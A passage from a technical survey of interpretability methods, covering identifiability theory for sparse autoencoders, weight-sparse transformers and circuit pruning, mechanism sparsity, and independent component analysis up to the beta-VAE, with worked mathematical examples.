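Suppose first that the dictionary is known and only the latents are unknown. If the largest absolute inner product between any two different directions is a small number $\mu$, then $k$ active features of strength 1 change the reading of any other feature by at most $k\mu$. But when there are many more directions than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and this guarantee covers only about $\sqrt{d}$ active features in $d$ dimensions.

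Small overlaps between pairs of feature directions are also not enough, in general, to tell which features are active. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are as spread out as they can be, but they add up to zero. If all three features are equally active, the activation is the same as if none were.

The restricted isometry property rules out such cases. It requires that for every $z$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries,

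$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for some $\delta$ below 1. In other words, any small group of directions must be nearly perpendicular, even though the whole dictionary cannot be. The limit is $2k$ because the difference between two codes with $k$ active latents each has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. If two such codes $z$ and $z'$ gave the same activation, then $D(z - z')$ would be zero, and the left-hand inequality would force $z = z'$. With a small enough $\delta$, minimising the L1 norm is guaranteed to find the right code, so there is no need to try every combination.

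Checking this property for a large dictionary is impractical because there are too many possible groups. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore considers only groups that occur in practice, each consisting of the latents active on either of two inputs. It finds that the dictionaries SAEs learn approximately satisfy this weaker condition.

If the dictionary is unknown too, recovering the features also requires that they occur in varied combinations. Peng and colleagues imagine a person looking out a window at a tree beside a sidewalk. The single word "sidewalktree" would save effort at first. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk, and "tree" and "sidewalk" would then be the better vocabulary. If the two always appeared together, the data would provide no way to separate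 them.

Peng and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. Suppose that a dictionary reproduces every activation exactly with at most $K$ active latents, that small groups of its directions are far enough from cancelling, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs with varied strengths. Then no comparable dictionary can reproduce the activations with fewer than $K$ active latents, and any other dictionary of the same size needs more than $K$. A smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least $2K$. The theorem does not rule out a larger dictionary with the same number of active latents.

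*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches a related condition without assuming that true features generated the data. It studies which dictionaries are stable, meaning that no small change lowers the L1 objective. A set of features is stable, whatever the angles between their directions, if the others can still take their full range of values when any one of them is off. Two features that are never both off can be unstable if their directions are close, because merging them then loses little.

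All this assumes that activations are linear in the features. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give a reason to expect this in classifiers. They suppose that the features determine the probability of each label through a linear map followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. If the last layer before the output is wide enough, then at the optimum of training, the part of the activation that affects the output is linear in the features. If the features are also sparse, and no $2k$ of their directions in the true map are linearly dependent, sparse coding can recover them. If the layer is too narrow, the best activations are generally nonlinear in the features. The theorem concerns the activation that feeds the output, so it has little bearing on the middle layers, where researchers usually train SAEs.

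### How SAEs enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty of the original SAE has a side effect called shrinkage. Take a single latent with a direction of length 1 and a true strength $a$. Training minimises

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

and the minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$. The penalty therefore does more than switch off weak latents, since it also makes the strong ones too small.

Several variants avoid this. The table shows which latents stay active for two tokens, given the same four scores before the activation function.

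| Variant | A latent stays active if its score is | Token A: 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 | Token B: 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | above zero | all four | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 |
| TopK, with $k = 2$ | positive and among the two largest for the token | 3.0, 2.0 | 0.9, 0.4 |
| BatchTopK, with an average of 2 | positive and among the four largest for both tokens together | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 0.9 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds of 1 | above the latent's own threshold | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 | none |

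TopK lets the experimenter set the number of active latents, but it gives a simple token as many as a complicated one. BatchTopK fixes only the average across a batch, so the number can vary between tokens. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, leaves scores above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its training penalises the number of active latents and, because a count has no useful gradient, uses an artificial gradient near the threshold.

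*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) describes a difference between ReLU and TopK latents that affects how to interpret them. Whether a ReLU latent is active depends only on its own score, but a TopK latent with a positive score can be inactive because other latents scored higher. An inactive TopK latent therefore does not always mean that the pattern it detects is absent.

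In a Gated SAE, one part of the encoder determines which latents are active, another estimates their strengths, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. Shi and colleagues report that at many sites in the tested models, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as the original design for the same quality of reconstruction. Most of the gain came from better directions, and only a small part from removing shrinkage. Human raters who did not know which SAE a latent came from found latents from the two designs about equally interpretable.

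Two further variants change what the latents have to reconstruct. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested portions of the dictionary, so the first few latents must give a usable reconstruction by themselves. An end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the network's output, so it uses fewer latents for activity that has little effect on behaviour.

All these designs can have dead latents, which are never active and so receive no signal from the reconstruction error. In experiments by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, up to 90% of latents died in very large TopK SAEs. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by starting the encoder as a copy of the dictionary and training dead latents on what the active ones failed to reconstruct.

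### What a one-layer encoder misses

An SAE computes its latents in one step instead of searching for the best ones, and in some cases no setting of the weights can make that step correct. Take three features in a plane, with directions

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1), \qquad d_3 = (0, 1)$$

and suppose that only one is active at a time, with varying strength. The latent for $d_2$ should be off at $2d_1 = (2,0)$ and at $2d_3 = (0,2)$. A ReLU latent is off everywhere on one side of a straight line, so it must also be off halfway between these points, at $(1,1)$. But $(1,1)$ is exactly $\sqrt{2}\,d_2$, where it should be on.

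TopK solves this case because it selects latents by comparing their scores. If each latent's score is the inner product with its own direction, the activation $(1,1)$ gives scores of 1, 1.41 and 1, and the activation $(2,0)$ gives 2, 1.41 and 0. With $k = 1$, TopK selects the right latent both times. With more active features, however, the same encoder can fail. Suppose two perpendicular features are both active with strength 1, and the direction of a third, inactive feature has an inner product of 0.6 with each of them. The third feature then scores 1.2 while the active features score 1 each, so TopK with $k = 2$ drops one of the active features. Other encoder weights can correct some of these errors, but when there are more latents than dimensions, no linear map can cancel every overlap.

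Nelson and colleagues measured how much this matters, using a variant of the TopK SAE that also allows negative latents. They created 768-dimensional data from 4,096 known directions and trained several SAEs on it from different random starting points. For the same input, the sets of active latents in two SAEs overlapped by 49%. When they kept the learned dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a step-by-step search, the overlap rose to 91%, so most of the disagreement had come from the encoder. When they trained SAEs with a five-step encoder, the overlap reached almost 100% and the mean squared reconstruction error fell from 0.318 to 0.001.

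The improvement carried over only partly to a real language model. On activations from Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder lowered the error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between runs fell from 53% to 38%. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training such an encoder. With either encoder, the latents predicted known concepts with about 91% accuracy.

One argument for keeping the encoder simple, which Shi and colleagues trace to the designers of the original and Gated SAEs, is that a network's own layers apply a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. If finding a feature takes a long search, the next layer may be unable to use it. A more powerful encoder might then describe the activation better but the computation worse. Nobody has yet tested this properly.

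### Recovery theorems for SAEs

The classical conditions say when a correct answer exists and is unique. It is a further question whether training an SAE leads to it.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can recover the true features under strict assumptions. Activations must be exact weighted sums of the true features, no two feature directions may have a positive inner product, and the SAE must have at least as many latents as there are features. The features must also be active so rarely that two are almost never active at once. The true directions then minimise the reconstruction error, and if the number of latents equals the number of features, they are the only solution apart from reordering.

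Without extreme sparsity, features can shrink or vanish. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, two features with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions. They nearly cancel, so the SAE returns strengths of 0.2 and 0. A better encoder would not help, because a single feature of strength 0.2 produces the same activation with fewer active latents.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses a wider family of methods. It assumes that features are non-negative and combine linearly. Its approximation of the loss also requires each of $n$ features to be active at most $1/n$ of the time, so that on average at most one feature is active per input. If the true directions overlap little, recovering them gives a loss close to zero. But when there are more latents than features, other solutions can also reach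 zero loss, and some contain none of the true features.

The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose again that the activation is $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and give an SAE three latents with directions

$$u = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1), \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1), \qquad -v$$

It can write $(1,0)$ as $0.707u + 0.707v$ and $(0,1)$ as $0.707u + 0.707(-v)$. The reconstruction is perfect, but no latent matches a true feature. An L1 penalty would disfavor this solution, since its activations sum to 1.414 instead of 1, and TopK with $k = 1$ would not allow it. Tang and colleagues' theorem concerns a loss without a penalty, so it mainly shows that good reconstruction is not enough to recover the true features. They also prove that training can get stuck. For example, one latent can respond to two features while another is dead, and no small change to just the encoder or just the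 dictionary reduces the error. Restarting dead latents can help training escape, and doing so lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B.

Tang and colleagues also built a benchmark with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature was active about 1% of the time, so about ten were active at once, which is well outside the range of their approximation. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs still recovered about 85% of the features, by the strict standard of a cosine similarity above 0.95. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none, and their best matches had average similarities of only 0.21 and 0.24. The theorems can thus be too pessimistic about some SAEs, while others fail even on data that fit the sparse linear model exactly. (The benchmark compares the true directions with the encoder's weights and not with the dictionary, so the ReLU dictionaries may be better than these scores suggest.)

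Better training may also help. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents an algorithm that adjusts the latents' biases during training. The paper proves that, under a particular statistical model, the algorithm recovers every true feature, even when there are more features than dimensions.

In real networks, the number of features may be far larger than the number of latents. For that case Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle: an SAE with $m$ latents recovers the most common features first. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features outside the $m$ most common. The SAE recovers feature $i$ if

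$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. The proof requires that every feature sometimes occurs without each of the others, that the number of active latents is right, and that training comes close to the lowest possible error. The guarantee is modest. If the frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, for instance, an SAE needs four times as many latents to double the number of guaranteed features. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than this.

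### Evidence from language models

The two-way comparison with neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity* made SAEs popular in 2023. That year, Cunningham and colleagues also found that dictionary directions in language models were easier to interpret than single neurons. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tested the method on a large commercial model, training SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. About 12 million of the latents in the largest SAE were ever active. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers fixed it at a very high value, the model generated text claiming that it was the bridge. The same year, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations and found that reconstruction improved predictably with the number of latents and the number active at once.

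None of these totals is a count of a model's features. Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Shi and colleagues point out that, according to its release notes, many of its latents probably overlap.

How sparse real activations are depends on how much error one accepts. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained SAEs on all layers of a model at once, with 64 latents per dimension and only 32 active at a time. The explained variance was between 0.89 and 0.92 for five Pythia models, but only 0.70 for the newer Llama 3.2 3B. Replacing the real activations at one layer with the reconstructions raised the Pythia models' prediction loss by 0.40 to 0.57, a considerable drop in quality. A few dozen latents can therefore capture most of the variation in an activation, but the model's predictions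 also depend on the rest.

The strongest recent evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who tested predictions of the recovery principle on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. If small SAEs find the most common true features, larger ones should find them too. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs. More common features were more likely to have such a match.

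A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 45 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost never that close, but two matched directions can still differ noticeably. The SAEs also shared an objective and training data, which could produce some agreement even without true features. In a second test, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15%, and usually about 1%, for principal component analysis. Similarity between the collections therefore cannot explain all of the agreement. An effect of the sparsity constraint itself is harder to rule out. SAEs that differ only in their random starting point also still learn partly different latents.

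Peng and colleagues also compared latents with known categories: the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. For each category, they chose the best-matching latent on one part of the data and tested it on another. At every level from broad to narrow, the average match was best in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. So the largest SAEs represented narrow categories without losing broad ones.

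In the same experiments, one latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the *Transformers* films. Its direction was close to a weighted sum of several directions from the SAE with 131,072 latents, which had separate latents for the films and the electrical device.

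## The case for sparse connections

An SAE may give the *Transformers* films and electrical transformers separate latents, but this does not explain how the network computes either latent from earlier ones, and each may depend slightly on thousands of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, note this problem in earlier work that built circuits from SAE latents. A circuit is the part of a network that performs one task, described as nodes joined by edges. The circuits in that earlier work had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

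One response is to make the connections sparse too. A short post from the same project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes the activation sparsity of SAEs from circuit sparsity, where most features have no connection to most others, and weight sparsity, where most of the network's weights are exactly zero. Weight sparsity guarantees circuit sparsity if we treat the network's own neurons and residual channels (the coordinates of the residual stream) as the features. It also makes those channels special in a way they aren't in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the residual stream would generally make the zero weights nonzero.

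### Training with few weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Training still computed updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection could return if its update was large enough. The networks started dense and became sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

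They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network must choose between two continuations. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that still reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. The algorithm deleted a node by mean ablation, which fixes its activation at the average over the training data so that it carries no information about the current input.

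On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

### Two circuits

Both of the following circuits rely on attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token so far, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it copies.

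The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. The head uses the second neuron as its value, so it copies a number whose sign determines which mark the network predicts. The circuit's main components have 41 edges, including the circuit's 9. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that researchers could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance.

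The bracket-counting circuit, from another model, decides whether to end a list with `]` or, if the list is nested, with `]]`. One attention channel is active at every opening bracket. A head averages this channel over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. With $b$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, the signal is roughly

$$\frac{b}{n}$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets gives 0.1 and a flat list with one gives 0.05, so the circuit answers correctly. But after 40 tokens the nested list gives only 0.05, so the network should wrongly predict a single bracket.

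Gao and colleagues found this failure on long lists in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. The circuit also implies the opposite error, which they produced by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. These are predictions about new inputs, which is the standard that Geiger and colleagues set for a good explanation.

For manual analysis, the researchers chose circuits that seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. The bracket circuit is harder to isolate than the string circuit because its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

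### Does pruning find the network's own circuit?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, though the advantage was less consistent on the third. However, the pruned circuits sometimes worked differently from the networks they came from.

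One test used a nonsensical task. After a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the pruned model had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. A model should not have a circuit for this task, but pruning found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of predicting "he" or "she" needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size is still somewhat informative. In other cases, pruning changed what a node responded to.

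Drori also tested whether a circuit predicts behaviour on new inputs. In sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", the pronoun refers to the first person. The pruning data contained only pairs of opposite gender, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by reversing the second's. The full model was right 89% of the time on such pairs and 81% of the time on same-gender pairs, so it cannot have relied on the second name alone. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found only the circuit that reverses the second name's gender, which always fails on same-gender pairs.

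A comment on Drori's post offers a possible explanation. Deleting a node has side effects, and an algorithm that can choose among many nodes may find deletions whose side effects happen to produce the right answer. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to delete to maximize the loss. A circuit would then have to work whether or not the other nodes were present.

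Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself. Drori's pruning also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their mean, which may have made the circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. In a stricter test, a supposedly irrelevant node could take any value that it takes on ordinary text, and this test was much harder for their early circuits to pass. The critique weakens the comparison of circuit sizes more than it weakens the bracket prediction, which Gao and colleagues confirmed in the unpruned model.

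### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did not use pruning. They asked whether a short description can predict the tokens on which a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

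To score a description $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except on the tokens that $f$ picks out. Let $L$ be the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight present only where $f$ applies. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_f}{L_{\text{off}} - L}$$

If a description is good, restoring the weight on the tokens it covers gives a recovery close to 100%, while restoring it on all the *other* tokens recovers almost nothing. To pass the test, a description needed at least 75% recovery on the tokens it covered and at most 25% on the others, and it could not apply to more than half of all tokens. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the *import* or *from* description scored 100% on the tokens it covered and 0% on the others.

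The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed. The last column uses the strictest test, which counts a weight only if its average score over ten new samples of text is reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
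| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison because they share their training data. By the strictest measure, the sparse model's share of interpretable weights is about six times the dense model's. Part of the gap may arise because weights are harder to measure in dense models, which spread computation across so many weights that removing one seldom has much effect. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed.

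Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models. More might have passed if the descriptions could have referred to more than a few neighbouring tokens and expressed conditions such as "inside an open string". The pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The test covers only *when* a weight matters, not what it computes, but it can still reveal detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the Python model seemed to detect numbers, but several of its nine input weights had narrower roles, such as responding to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

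### What sparse weights cost

Setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

Much of this inefficiency comes from hardware. The fastest units of a graphics processor multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they are poorly suited to scattered nonzero weights. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible units. Training also leaves many neurons dead. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge in late 2026. Weight-sparse training is therefore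 not a practical way to build a leading language model.

### Getting back to dense models

To apply the method to an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it and connect the two with bridges. A bridge before each attention or MLP block translates activations between the models. Its encoder applies a linear map and keeps only the largest results, and its decoder is linear. Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through, for matching the dense model's output.

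The researchers tested this on a dense model with four layers. In a bridged sparse model, they found a channel that records the type of quotation mark. They gave both models a double-quoted string, set the channel to the value it takes for a single-quoted string, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

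These results are preliminary because they cover two hand-picked channels and one small dense model. They show that the translated directions can steer the dense model, but not that the model computes its answer by the same steps. The parasite features found by Sutter and colleagues can also steer a model without being the variables it uses.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work directly on a dense model's weights. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ by a product of two sparse matrices:

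$$W \approx AB$$

Each coordinate between $A$ and $B$ then reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. On several standard tasks, circuits made of these coordinates usually needed fewer edges than circuits made from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input. The method also used less than 1% as much data. It worked on one matrix at a time in models with up to 27 billion parameters, but the researchers replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once only in GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model. Unlike weight-sparse training, this approach again constrains the mapping rather than the model, so the sparsity of $A$ and $B$ need not reflect any structure in the original model.

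Other work suggests that compact circuits may not require sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model with ordinary weights but only eight active MLP neurons per layer at each token. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce its individual predictions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as SAEs do. If this finding holds widely, researchers can trace some circuits without retraining the model or learning a dictionary.

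### When sparse influences identify the parts

The experiments with sparse weights do not establish that sparse connections lead to the *true* parts. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) proved that sparse connections can identify the true factors in another setting, where hidden factors produce a sequence of observations. In their example, a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball. Each image depends on the three positions through an unknown nonlinear function, and the aim is to recover each position as a separate latent. When the function is nonlinear, assuming that the factors are independent is not enough to recover them.

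Mechanism sparsity is the additional assumption that each factor depends on only a few factors from earlier moments, and that each outside action, such as a command to the robot, affects only a few factors. The method learns the latents together with a graph of their influences and penalises each arrow in the graph.

A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that two factors each depend only on their own past, apart from some random noise:

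$$z_1' = 0.8\, z_1, \qquad z_2' = 0.2\, z_2$$

where the prime marks the next moment. This graph has two arrows. If a model learns the mixtures $u = z_1 + z_2$ and $v = z_1 - z_2$ instead, they follow

$$u' = 0.5\,u + 0.3\,v, \qquad v' = 0.3\,u + 0.5\,v$$

and the graph needs four arrows. The penalty therefore favours the true factors. But if $u$ and $v$ were the true factors, the penalty would still favour $z_1$ and $z_2$, and would give the wrong answer. The extended version of the work, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024), has a general example of this kind, in which two very different graphs fit the same data.

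The theorems rely on several conditions to exclude such cases. The learned model must match the data exactly, with no more arrows than the true graph. The influences must be strong and varied enough, which rules out simple linear equations like the ones above. No factor may affect another within a single time step, which is more plausible if the camera takes images frequently.

The last condition for separating a factor from the rest is that no other factor in the graph shares all of its incoming and outgoing arrows. A graph satisfies this if every factor influences its own future and no two factors influence each other. The table shows the arrows for the tree, the robot and the ball, first when the robot ignores the ball and then when it follows the ball.

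| Factor | Depends on (robot ignores ball) | Influences (robot ignores ball) | Depends on (robot follows ball) | Influences (robot follows ball) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | tree | tree, robot, ball | tree | tree, robot, ball |
| Robot | tree, robot | robot, ball | tree, robot, ball | robot, ball |
| Ball | tree, robot, ball | ball | tree, robot, ball | robot, ball |

When the robot ignores the ball, the robot can bump into the tree and push the ball, but the ball does not affect the robot. This graph meets the condition, so the method can recover all three positions. When the robot follows the ball, the robot and the ball have the same arrows. The method can still separate the tree, but its other two latents may each mix the robot with the ball.

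Actions can supply the missing information. If a command affects only the robot, the method can recover the robot's position regardless of the other influences. Actions that affect more than one factor can also work. With three factors and three actions that each affect a different pair, each factor is affected by a different combination of actions, so the method can recover all three factors.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data, using a random neural network to turn ten factors into 20-dimensional observations. With a suitable penalty, their latents matched the true factors better than those of other methods, most of which found the right information but left it mixed across latents. The penalty also helped, though less, on all but one of the datasets that broke one of the theorem's conditions. In that dataset, the factors' influences over time did not vary enough.

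## The case for statistical independence

When observations are a linear function of hidden factors, researchers can usually recover them if the factors are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. Researchers do not need to assume that few factors are active or that few influence one another. Independence also makes interpretation easier, because a person can study one latent without keeping track of the rest. But independence no longer guarantees recovery when the function is nonlinear, and many concepts people care about are correlated.

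### Separating mixed sources

Suppose that two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices:

$$x = As$$

where $s$ holds the voices, $x$ the recordings and the matrix $A$ the unknown weights. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the voices from the recordings alone.

ICA starts by subtracting the mean from each recording. It then whitens the recordings, combining and rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. If the voices are independent, the whitened recordings differ from them only by an unknown rotation. ICA cannot find this rotation from correlations, because whitened data stay uncorrelated after any rotation, so it looks for the rotation whose outputs are least like a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

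This works because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. One measure is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, positive for a distribution with heavy tails and negative for a flat one. If two independent sources each have variance 1 and excess kurtosis $\kappa$, an output at an angle $\theta$ to the first source has excess kurtosis

$$\kappa\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$$

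This equals $\kappa$ at 0 and 90 degrees, where the output is one of the sources, and only half as much at 45 degrees.

For example, suppose two independent sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are fair coin flips with values $+1$ or $-1$. A 45-degree rotation gives the outputs $(s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt2$. These are uncorrelated, but they are not independent because exactly one of them is zero at any time, so ICA would not select them. An L1 penalty would, just as it favours a rotated dictionary when two features are usually active together. Independence can therefore identify sources that are always active, in cases where sparsity selects the wrong ones.

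The method fails if both sources are Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 have the joint density

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A plot of the data is a round cloud, and it looks the same after any rotation. The rotated coordinates are again independent Gaussians, so no amount of data can show which axes are the true ones. A single Gaussian source does no harm. The other sources fix their own axes, and the Gaussian one must lie along the axis that remains.

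### Why nonlinear mixing breaks the guarantee

If any smooth, invertible function may mix the sources, independence does almost nothing to identify them. For example, height and weight are correlated among adults. Suppose we replace each person's height with its percentile, and each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The two percentiles are independent by construction. Starting with weight and then ranking height among people of the same weight gives a different independent pair. Both pairs keep all the information, and independence gives no reason to prefer either. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved the general result in 1999. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) summarises it as showing that infinitely many solutions have independent components unless the problem has additional structure.

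Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that a wrong solution can mix every factor into every latent. Their proof starts from true factors that are independent and transforms them as follows:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
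3. Rotate the Gaussians so that every output depends on every input. As the cloud is round, the outputs are again independent standard Gaussians.
4. Undo step 2, and then undo step 1.

The new latents have exactly the same distribution as the true factors. The table shows these steps for two pictures. In this example, brightness and size are uniform between 0 and 1, so each value is its own percentile.

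| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True brightness and size | 0.84, 0.50 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| As Gaussian values | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Sum and difference, divided by $\sqrt2$ | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.41, 0.00 |
| New latents | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.92, 0.50 |

Only the size differs between the two pictures, but both new latents change.

For any process that generates pictures from brightness and size, a second process can start from the new latents, reverse the transformation and then continue like the first. Both processes produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, so no learning method can determine from the pictures alone which process made them. Yet a representation that is disentangled for one process is entangled for the other. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even unlimited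 data would not resolve this ambiguity.

The theorem covers every possible generating process, but real ones may be more restricted. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires an assumption about the model, so that it reaches a particular solution, and an assumption about the data, so that this solution is the true one.

### The beta-VAE and a large experiment

The theorem challenged a popular line of research that aimed to learn disentangled representations without labels. Most of its methods built on the variational autoencoder (VAE). For each input, a VAE's encoder gives a mean and a variance for every latent. The network draws random latents accordingly, and the decoder rebuilds the input from them. The beta-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, maximises

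$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

averaged over the data. The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the distance between the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid x)$ and a prior $p(z)$ in which the latents are independent standard Gaussians. An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$, and a larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty.

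On average, the penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x; z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $I(x; z)$ is the amount of information that the latents carry about the input, and $q(z)$ is the distribution of the latents over the whole dataset. The second part pushes the latents towards independence, but the first also makes the network discard information. Later variants such as FactorVAE therefore add a penalty on dependence between latents alone.

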